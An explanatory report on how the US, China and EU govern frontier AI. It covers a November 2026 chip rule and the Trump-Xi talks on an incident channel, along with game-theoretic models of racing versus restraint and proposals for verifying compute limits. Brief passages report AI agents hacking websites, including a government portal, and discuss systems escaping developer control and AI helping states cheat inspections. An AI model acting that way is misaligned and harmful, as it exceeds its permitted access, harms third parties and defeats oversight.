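# Great-power governance of frontier AI: joint crisis management or competitive escalation

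## What crisis management and competitive escalation mean for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those that developers are training to surpass them. The United States and China compete to lead in it. The European Union builds few such systems but writes some of the strictest rules for them, and no international body has authority over all three. Since September 2026 the US administration has officially called AI "super intelligence", or SI, so in American statements the term covers AI in general and does not imply a system that surpasses humans.

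Dealings between the great powers over frontier AI could move toward joint crisis management or competitive escalation. Joint crisis management consists of measures by which rivals keep an incident from growing into conflict or wider harm, without settling their rivalry. Competitive escalation is a sequence in which each side answers the other's move with a stronger one, in technology controls, secrecy, speed of development or force. Events in a single week of November 2026 suggest that the two can happen together, so evidence for one does not necessarily count against the other.

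### One week in November 2026

On Monday 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a new rule on advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers not only chip shipments but also rented computing power, which Chinese companies had been getting through data centres in other countries. President Donald Trump was setting off for China at the time, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). He met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The rule took effect the same day, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) confirms.

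According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called at the meeting for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, and Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. A day later, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

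The US cabinet is split over China, but that does not explain why Washington talked to Beijing while putting pressure on it, because the same official was running both tracks. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the lead US official on relations with China and has worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng on the AI dialogue, and that his department directed and wrote the chip rule with the National Security Council. When CNBC asked him how the two tracks fitted together, Bessent said the matter had "two very different" components: a race in which the United States must stay ahead, and an understanding about human control of military action that in his view had nothing to do with competition (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions’*).

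That week combined a new technology control with talks about an incident channel, through which one government would warn the other of a serious AI incident. The channel was still a plan when the leaders met, and nobody has shown one in operation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described the summit beforehand as an attempt to bring the idea closer to fruition.

### Harmony, cooperation and discord

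Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each actor pursues its own interest without regard for the others, yet its policies automatically help them reach their goals. In discord, governments' policies obstruct one another, and governments fail to bring them into line. Cooperation also starts from policies that do not fit together, but governments adjust them to one another through coordination.

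Cooperation therefore presupposes conflicting interests. Under harmony, governments have nothing to adjust, so an agreement would add nothing. For example, if each government makes its developers block requests for help with a pathogen, purely to protect its own people, both populations are safer without either government asking the other for anything. An incident channel requires cooperation, because a government that reports a runaway system admits a weakness to its rival and may reveal something about what its laboratories can do. An agreement must overcome that reason to stay silent. The chip rule is a clear case of discord, since Washington intends it to obstruct a Chinese goal.

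Shared fears do not settle which of the three conditions holds. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that policymakers in very different systems worry about the same four dangers: attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. The list is plausible, but the article itself grants that "shared anxiety is not a policy". Two governments can both fear losing control of AI, and each can still conclude that it should reach the frontier before a rival it considers less careful.

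Keohane's distinction also gives a practical test for cooperation, which is to look for a policy that one side changed to accommodate the other. A government that does what it would have done anyway has not cooperated, even if it signs a friendly communiqué.

### Two ladders

Crisis management and competitive escalation both come in degrees. The table lists the levels of each side by side, in order of seriousness, with an invented example for each level. Levels in the same row don't otherwise correspond. A government can be at a high level of one and a low level of the other, or at several levels at once.

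| Management | Example | Escalation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | AI agents from one country break into the other's power grid, and neither capital knows whom to call | Open competition | Each government backs its own developers and declares that it must win |
| Warning of incidents | One government tells the other that a system has escaped its developer's control | Technology controls | One side withholds chips, the other withholds AI techniques |
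| Exchange of testing practice | Officials compare how they check a model for dangerous abilities before release | Secrecy | Both sides classify test results and hide incidents |
| Agreed limits | Both promise that a human will decide on every major military operation | Speed over safety | A government waives tests because the rival is close to a release |
| Verified limits | Inspectors confirm that no developer trains a model above an agreed size | Force | One side sabotages the other's data centres |

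Crisis management covers the lower levels of cooperation, where rivals warn each other of incidents and exchange testing practices. They can do both in the middle of a race because neither requires a government to give up any capability. A narrow limit on use, such as a rule for a military emergency, may still count as crisis management. Verified limits on what each side may build are arms control and would change the rivalry itself.

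The United States and China have moved slightly beyond having no contact over AI incidents. The risk of having no contact became clearer in 2026, when the US developer OpenAI acknowledged that its agents, programs that carry out online tasks on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if a similar incident hit American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The two leaders agreed in September to set up the incident channel. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

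After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the leaders had even agreed on a limit, that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have yet to decide which operations count as major. It is also unclear whether the understanding requires either military to change its plans. If both meant to keep humans in charge anyway, Keohane would call it harmony rather than cooperation. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, in which case a real limit would constrain it.

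The United States and China have no verified limits on frontier AI, but inspectors could use computing operations as a unit of measurement. GCSP notes that South Korea's decree, a Chinese standards framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all point to roughly 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps in a training run, as the threshold for a frontier system.

It is disputed whether modest cooperation leads to more ambitious agreements. Cooperation on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance began with narrow, practical measures and then expanded, according to the same article. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another US think tank, told the press before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also said that one reason for the present thaw is Trump's confidence that the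 United States is ahead, which gives him room to approve talks. If that is right, the talks could end if a Chinese model closed the gap.

The evidence is strongest for the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race. Both governments also use technology controls or plan to. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI escapes control or spreads improperly. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the proposal on 11 November, five days before the American chip rule came out, so the proposal cannot have been a response to that rule. The timing matters because, under the definition used here, competition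 becomes escalation only when one government tightens controls because the other did, rather than for its own reasons.

The higher levels of escalation involve arguments and preparations. Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This is an argument for speed, but it does not show that anyone has skipped a test. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's AI and drone capabilities, which is preparation for using force but still some way short of using it.

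### How the three powers govern frontier AI

A government can only warn a rival about incidents that it knows of, so the channel between capitals depends on the rules at home.

In the United States, federal rules for AI developers are mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order told agencies to design a scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to covered models before release, and it rejected mandatory licensing. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) described it as a legally non-binding agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The Accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify a regulator or set a deadline for reporting, according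 to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. No federal law imposes these duties, and bills that would have done so have stalled in Congress. A separate White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for the government to receive incident reports, but it does not have a regulator's powers.

Some US states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including model theft and loss-of-control events, and New York's RAISE Act requires reports within about 72 hours. The federal government's binding tool is export control, which targets foreigners.

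China works through administrative rules and state direction. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has called for safety testing, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. Officials have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. These steps suggest that Beijing can order what Washington has to request, but according to Delo, oversight is split among several ministries and agencies, with no central body for AI safety. Many of the best technical experts, Delo adds, work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. Beijing may therefore have the power to find out about an incident but lack the experts to understand it.

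The European Union relies on binding law. Its AI Act imposes obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models because of the models' systemic risks.

US AI policy has grown more like China's, and the familiar contrast between an American free market and Chinese state control is out of date. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), compares the powers by how much direct control the state exerts and how concentrated private power is. In this comparison, China combines strong control with firms that serve state objectives, and the EU regulates assertively in the face of concentrated private power. US federal policy has moved towards state influence over the whole technology, from chips to applications, chiefly in the name of beating China. This resemblance is not a step towards cooperation, because two states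 that enlist their companies in a contest may find it harder to restrain either the companies or the contest.

A few American firms control most of the frontier models. CERRE, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, considers the rest of the industry more fragmented than policy debate assumes. American companies such as Nvidia also design the leading chips, and Washington decides which ones China may buy. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, and they have ordered few. Bessent, who is hardly neutral, attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, in which he thinks it is "probably many years behind". Trump has warned that the Chinese will make their own chips if the United States does not sell to them.

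### Signs to watch

Leaders' statements are poor evidence of whether governments are moving toward crisis management or escalation. On 19 November Trump spoke against any global regulation that would stifle AI. The next day he announced guardrails with Xi and told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence. The table lists actions of this kind that outsiders can at least partly observe.

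| What to observe | Points to joint crisis management | Points to competitive escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the incident channel | A government reports a real incident through it | A government learns of the other's incident from the press or its spies |
| Written terms | Both sides publish the same definition of an incident and name who answers the line | No text appears, or the two accounts conflict |
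| Timetable of talks | Meetings go ahead after a new control or a scandal | One side cancels in reply |
| Technology controls | A government eases a control in return for something | Each control draws a stronger one |
| Reporting at home | Developers must tell their own government quickly | Developers may keep incidents to themselves |
| Testing before release | The two sides share methods, then results | A government drops tests and cites the rival's pace |
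| Limits on military AI | A written limit, with a way to check it | New autonomous forces and no agreed limit |

The signs will not always agree, and in November they conflicted. The talks went ahead despite the chip rule and a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, which China's foreign ministry called a smear. But technology controls had moved one step toward escalation, and the significance of that step depends on whether Beijing responds. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) notes that the US–China trade truce expires in January 2027, which gives Beijing an early occasion to respond.

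## Why rival states race or hold back

Whether Beijing retaliates against the chip rule depends on what its leaders think they would gain and what they expect Washington to do next. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on someone else's choice, is a way to set out such calculations. It describes a situation by its players, their possible moves and their payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Frontier AI is unusual because racing may endanger the racer as well as the rival, so even a government that cares only about its own interests may have a reason to hold back.

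### A worked example

The following game uses invented numbers for illustration. Two rival states each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restrain their frontier AI development or race. The table gives the first state's payoffs, and the second state's payoffs are symmetric.

| First state | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | −1 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |

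If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose the technology is dangerous. Each state that races adds a probability p of a disaster in which each state loses L. On average, each state loses pL if one state races and 2pL if both do.

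| First state | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 3 | −1 − pL |
| Races | 4 − pL | 1 − 2pL |

Racing is better against a rival that restrains only if 4 − pL > 3, which means pL < 1. Racing is better against a rival that races only if 1 − 2pL > −1 − pL, which means pL < 2. The type of game therefore depends on pL.

| Expected loss from each racer (pL) | Best choice for either state | Type of game |
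|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Race, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 1 and 2 | Do what the rival does | Assurance game |
| Above 2 | Restrain, whatever the rival does | Restraint dominates |

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it does not. The outcome therefore depends on what each side believes about its rival. If p = 0.15 and L = 10, pL is 1.5. The payoff for mutual restraint is still 3, but the payoffs are now 2.5 for racing alone, −2.5 for holding back alone, and −2 for a mutual race. If the first state believes its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q − 2.5(1 − q), or 5.5q − 2.5, from holding back and 2.5q − 2(1 − q), or 4.5q − 2, from racing. Holding back is at least as good as racing when q is 0.5 or more.

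Two governments can share the same fear and both prefer mutual restraint, yet still race because each sees only a 40 per cent chance that the other will hold back. To hold back itself, a state needs to be at least 2 − pL confident that its rival will too. The required confidence falls as a government's fear of the technology rises, from 80 per cent at pL = 1.2 to 20 per cent at pL = 1.8.

A state's choice also depends on the penalty for restraining alone. Some strategists expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could stand in for human thinking in most economic and military tasks, would leave the slower power at the mercy of the faster one. James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a state that falls behind keeps its nuclear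 deterrent and loses less. If that raises the payoff for restraining alone from −1 to 0, the upper threshold drops from 2 to 1, and each state should restrain once pL passes 1, whatever it expects its rival to do.

The three types of game do not depend on these particular numbers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability exceeds it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone). At moderate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster progress in safety favours pacing but never removes the racing equilibrium altogether.

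Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety knowledge, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A US administration that regards its lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models would find it hard to pause and let China catch up.

### Repetition and hidden cheating

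Governments usually make this decision more than once. If both states choose anew in every round, and we ignore the danger by setting p to zero, each round on its own is again a prisoner's dilemma. But each state can now threaten to race in all later rounds if it catches the other racing.

The force of that threat depends on δ, the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 8 today. δ is lower for a government that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

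If both states keep holding back, each gets 3 per round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 4 per round until the other state finds out after k rounds. Both then race and get 1 per round, so the cheating state's total is (4 − 3δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

At δ = 0.8, cooperation survives if cheating stays hidden for four rounds (δᵏ ≈ 0.41) but fails if it stays hidden for five (δᵏ ≈ 0.328, just under a third). Restraint is worth 15, while cheating is worth about 13.9 if it stays hidden for four rounds and about 15.1 if it stays hidden for five.

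| Weight of the next round (δ) | Longest hidden cheating that cooperation survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round |
| 0.7 | 3 rounds |
| 0.8 | 4 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds |
| 0.95 | 21 rounds |

Verification, in which one party or a trusted third party checks that another is keeping a commitment, makes k smaller. If a round lasts three months and δ is 0.8, an agreement holds when inspectors would find a secret training run within a year, but collapses when they would need fifteen months. Inspectors therefore need to find cheating before the cheat has gained more than it stands to lose, but they don't have to prevent it.

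Verification would not help in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains by racing even when it knows its rival is holding back. In the assurance game, it helps even without repetition, because evidence of a rival's restraint raises the probability a state assigns to that rival holding back.

Fudenberg and Koh find that delay has the same effect when developers hide their newest capabilities. If rivals take longer to see a new system, a firm can build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking away more attractive. AI developers do use models internally that the public has not seen, so a government that watches only public releases would notice a breakaway late.

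But better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists study firms that can each stop development permanently. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If firms find out slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can be self-sustaining. But if they expect to find out fairly quickly, each is tempted to let its rival stop first and follow only after confirmation.

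The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational and would ever stop. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, but when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, and a modest improvement in detection can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have happened, while a larger improvement would restore it. In theory, then, a half-built inspection system could do harm.

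### Leads, prizes and accumulating risks

Many later models build on one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in this model, each competitor has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a competitor's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every competitor with nothing. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to do the same.

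The larger the leader's lead, the more safety it can maintain and still win. Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader has a capability of 0.9 and the laggard 0.6, and that each competitor's score is its capability minus its safety level. If the laggard abandons safety completely, it scores 0.6, and the leader still wins with any safety level below 0.3. If the two were equally capable, neither could maintain any safety and be certain of winning.

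Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Stafford and colleagues also found competition especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. This fits Kyle Chan's observation that American confidence in its lead has made talks with China easier to approve. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, doubts that secrecy could keep competitors far apart. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and he expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under wartime security.

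The decision to race depends as much on the value of winning as on the size of the lead. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares that value with the danger. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating is 20, before subtracting the harm. If the harm is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20, it is a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

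In this model, restraint is never the dominant strategy, however large the harm. One country's acceleration brings the whole danger, so a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no risk by joining in. In the worked example above, each racer adds risk, so a high enough pL makes restraint the best choice even against a racer. A government that reads such models should therefore ask whether a second reckless developer would make matters much worse. One developer may be enough to bring the whole danger if its system escapes and spreads, but two sets of careless laboratories would probably produce more accidents in cyberattacks or biology than one.

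Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely in any one round and when ordinary AI products pay well at the baseline pace. Governments that expect AGI next year have little future cooperation to lose, so short timelines weaken restraint when it would matter most. If both sides knew which round would be the last, neither would hold back in that round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

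In another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root first models the rivalry between the United States and China as a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He then adds, in turn, "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might bring), repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

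Only Root's final extension points towards cooperation. It includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI from spreading to others, which is a narrower goal than slowing each other down.

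In the worked example's terms, a wonder weapon raises the payoff for racing alone and lowers the payoff for restraining alone, while accumulating risk raises pL. Root's result on repetition is more surprising, because textbooks treat repetition as the way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that race in every round are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by restraining alone. The threat of later punishment also loses its force if a first strike could leave the victim unable to punish. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

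Researchers disagree about whether a shared danger would restrain rival states. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on AI that surpasses humans. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even despite an existential risk. In its model, the winner gets nearly the whole prize. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a runner-up would get. The case for racing is weaker if a country could copy or buy most of the benefits a year later.

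Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that faster AI development could be stabilising. In her view, the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate, and faster development would shorten that period. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development is already making developers cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Kreps's argument works only if the ambiguity ends before the race causes a disaster, so it assumes a low pL.

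### What rivals can share

Even governments that want mutual restraint may worry that joint technical work would strengthen the other side, because some safety techniques also improve performance. For example, developers train models on human feedback to make them better behaved, and the same training makes the models more useful.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each of four kinds of joint work would advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give a malicious partner an opportunity to cause harm.

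| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Developing a way to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Partners learn about each other's hardware, or plant a hidden flaw that lets them fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing test software or a research computer | A partner uses the same equipment to build stronger models |
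| Evaluations | Developing tests for dangerous abilities | Test methods reveal how to get more out of a model, or what a government knows about weapons |

They judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas, though they don't advise against trying the others. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know. A verification method checks a claim, such as the size of a data centre, and usually doesn't make the model more capable. To guard against hidden flaws, the partners could publish the code and pay outsiders to find mistakes in it.

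Evaluations are harder for rivals to share because testers must draw out a model's full abilities to learn the worst it can do, and the techniques they use can also help a rival improve its own models. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their products. Tests for cyberattacks or weapons may also include secret questions, which is seldom a problem with tests for false or biased answers.

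This distinction applies to the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected in November. Officials would give little away by describing when they test a model, who signs off on the results and what would stop a release. They would be more exposed if they handed over the prompts and tools that bring out dangerous abilities.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues note that both sides benefited from fewer accidents and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Jeffrey Ding's research, which Hatz summarises, suggests that sharing complicated safety technology requires much more trust because the helper must reveal more. General advice on securing an AI laboratory is closer to the early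 devices, while sharing a safety method that depends on a particular model's inner workings would reveal more and so require more trust.

Chinese and American institutions also worry about many of the same things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement about transparency towards users. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that the Trump administration has since revoked. Institutions may also be unwilling to make concessions on the risks they write about.

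### What inspectors could check

Proposals for verifying limits on AI focus on physical things because these are hard to hide or copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to declare large groups of AI chips and accept continuous inspection of how they use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because undeclared data centres would be difficult to find. The table combines these proposals with the methods that Bucknall and colleagues discuss.

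| What to check | Possible methods | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Track them, spot-check shipments, build in devices that report on use or switch the chip off | Owners may tamper with the devices, and the parties must agree on which chips count |
| Data centres | Station inspectors on site; measure electricity, heat and network traffic from outside | Outside measurements give only clues, and a secret site may escape notice |
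| Training runs | Confirm the computing power used; limit the speed of connections between chips | Developers may spread training over several sites, or find methods that need less computing power |
| Model tests | Audit a test so that outsiders can confirm the reported result | Methods are immature, and joint tests may require access to the model |

Training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data, while running a finished model for customers usually requires less of this exchange. If inspectors make sure that connections between groups of chips stay slow, a country can keep using its AI services but has trouble training a new frontier model on the same chips.

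Checks on computing power also become less meaningful as developers learn to get the same capabilities from fewer operations. The parties would have to keep lowering limits such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and negotiate each reduction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists verification methods that researchers must start developing before governments need them. It also cautions that highly capable AI could help a government cheat, and that verification may be very hard to protect against it. If both points hold, governments that wait for proof of danger before seeking an agreement may no longer be able to verify one.

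Letting inspectors read a model's weights is riskier than letting them count chips, because they might copy the weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without paying to develop it. Joint testing carries a similar risk if it gives a partner privileged access to the model. Developers also keep the details of their own security confidential to guard against such copying.

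This problem has partial solutions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on standards for securing model weights, with a third party confirming that a developer meets them without seeing the weights. Researchers are also studying zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. Neither method is ready to support an arms control treaty. For now, inspectors could measure how much computing power a country uses far more reliably than what its models can do, so a verifiable agreement would probably have to limit computing power rather than dangerous abilities.

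### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Many of these ideas come from nuclear arms control. Hatz reviewed 43 works on the lessons of nuclear history for AI. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, could harm whole societies, and have set great powers competing for the lead. Advanced chips, like uranium and plutonium, are scarce inputs that governments can try to control.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on inspection. AI is a general-purpose digital technology that is hard to detect, and private companies do much of the development. A country cannot give up its data centres and keep its economy running, as it could if it gave up nuclear weapons. Plutonium has few uses outside reactors and bombs, while the same chip could run a hospital's software and later help train a prohibited model. Inspectors would therefore have to check what people do with AI chips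 as well as how many they have.

Cold War practice offers useful techniques. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so the inspected country could predict what the visitors would learn. American and Soviet scientists also worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests, which contributed to later agreements. Rivals could do similar work on AI now, before they agree on any limit.

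The history of nuclear arms control is less encouraging. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. According to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An American proposal to freeze AI training at present levels while Washington limits China's access to chips would raise the same suspicion in Beijing.

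Arms control also involves more than one kind of game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, separates building nuclear weapons from using them. In its example, a state loses 1 by building weapons and takes 2 from its rival if it gets them first, which makes building a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons under mutual assured destruction is, on certain assumptions, a stag hunt, because each side is content to hold fire if it expects the other to do the same. Building and using AI may differ in a similar way. This would explain how Trump and Xi could agree on human control of military operations, which concerns use, while both countries kept racing to build. Bessent's separation of the two matters also makes sense on this reading.

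### Who decides, and what they believe

All these models simplify who makes the decisions. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government sets a pace and its companies follow, but in the United States the companies set much of the pace themselves. An American president who wanted to restrain development would first need a way to make several competing firms comply, whereas Beijing could order its firms to do so. A promise to restrain development would therefore be a different kind of commitment for each government.

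AI firms also face a coordination problem. *Racing to Ruin* recalls that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. In September Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down, and other American AI leaders voiced support. Critics answered that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. The episode is hard for Beijing to interpret because executives' statements do not bind their government, and the firms may be asking for something that would also suit their business.

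Companies also respond to pressures that models of competition between states leave out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, though pessimistic about racing, concludes that well-designed legal liability could deter a developer from releasing an unsafe system. A government can impose such liability at home without foreign agreement or verification abroad.

A government might also combine racing with restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a country in a race has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Washington's chip rule serves the second without changing the speed of American laboratories. A government might give up one priority and keep the other. Rival states may also have different goals. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the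 most advanced models and China more about spreading AI through its economy. If coming first is worth less to Beijing, it has less reason to race, although American officials may not believe that.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody knows the true value of p or L, so governments act on estimates, which can differ. If, in the worked example, one state puts pL at 1.5 and its rival puts it at 0.5, the rival will race in a single round whatever the other state does. The more worried state would prefer mutual restraint, but because it expects its rival to race, it would get −2.5 from restraint and −2 from racing, so it races too. Inspections would not change this outcome, because the rival's choice does not depend on what it learns about the other side. Evidence about the danger itself might change it, such as test results both governments trusted. But Bucknall and colleagues expect rivals to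 find cooperation harder on joint evaluations, among other areas.

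## The US–China channel for AI incidents

An incident channel requires less of rival governments than joint testing, because each can pass on a warning without revealing its methods. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommended incident reporting as a lower-risk subject for talks with China than technical cooperation, which might make Chinese AI more capable as well as safer. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026, more than two years after their first official talks on AI.

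### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held those first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) describe President Biden's China policy as strategic competition "with an eye toward coexistence", and the AI talks were part of the effort to coexist. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Kimmel writes that past efforts either turned into airings of grievances or were derailed by unrelated disputes.

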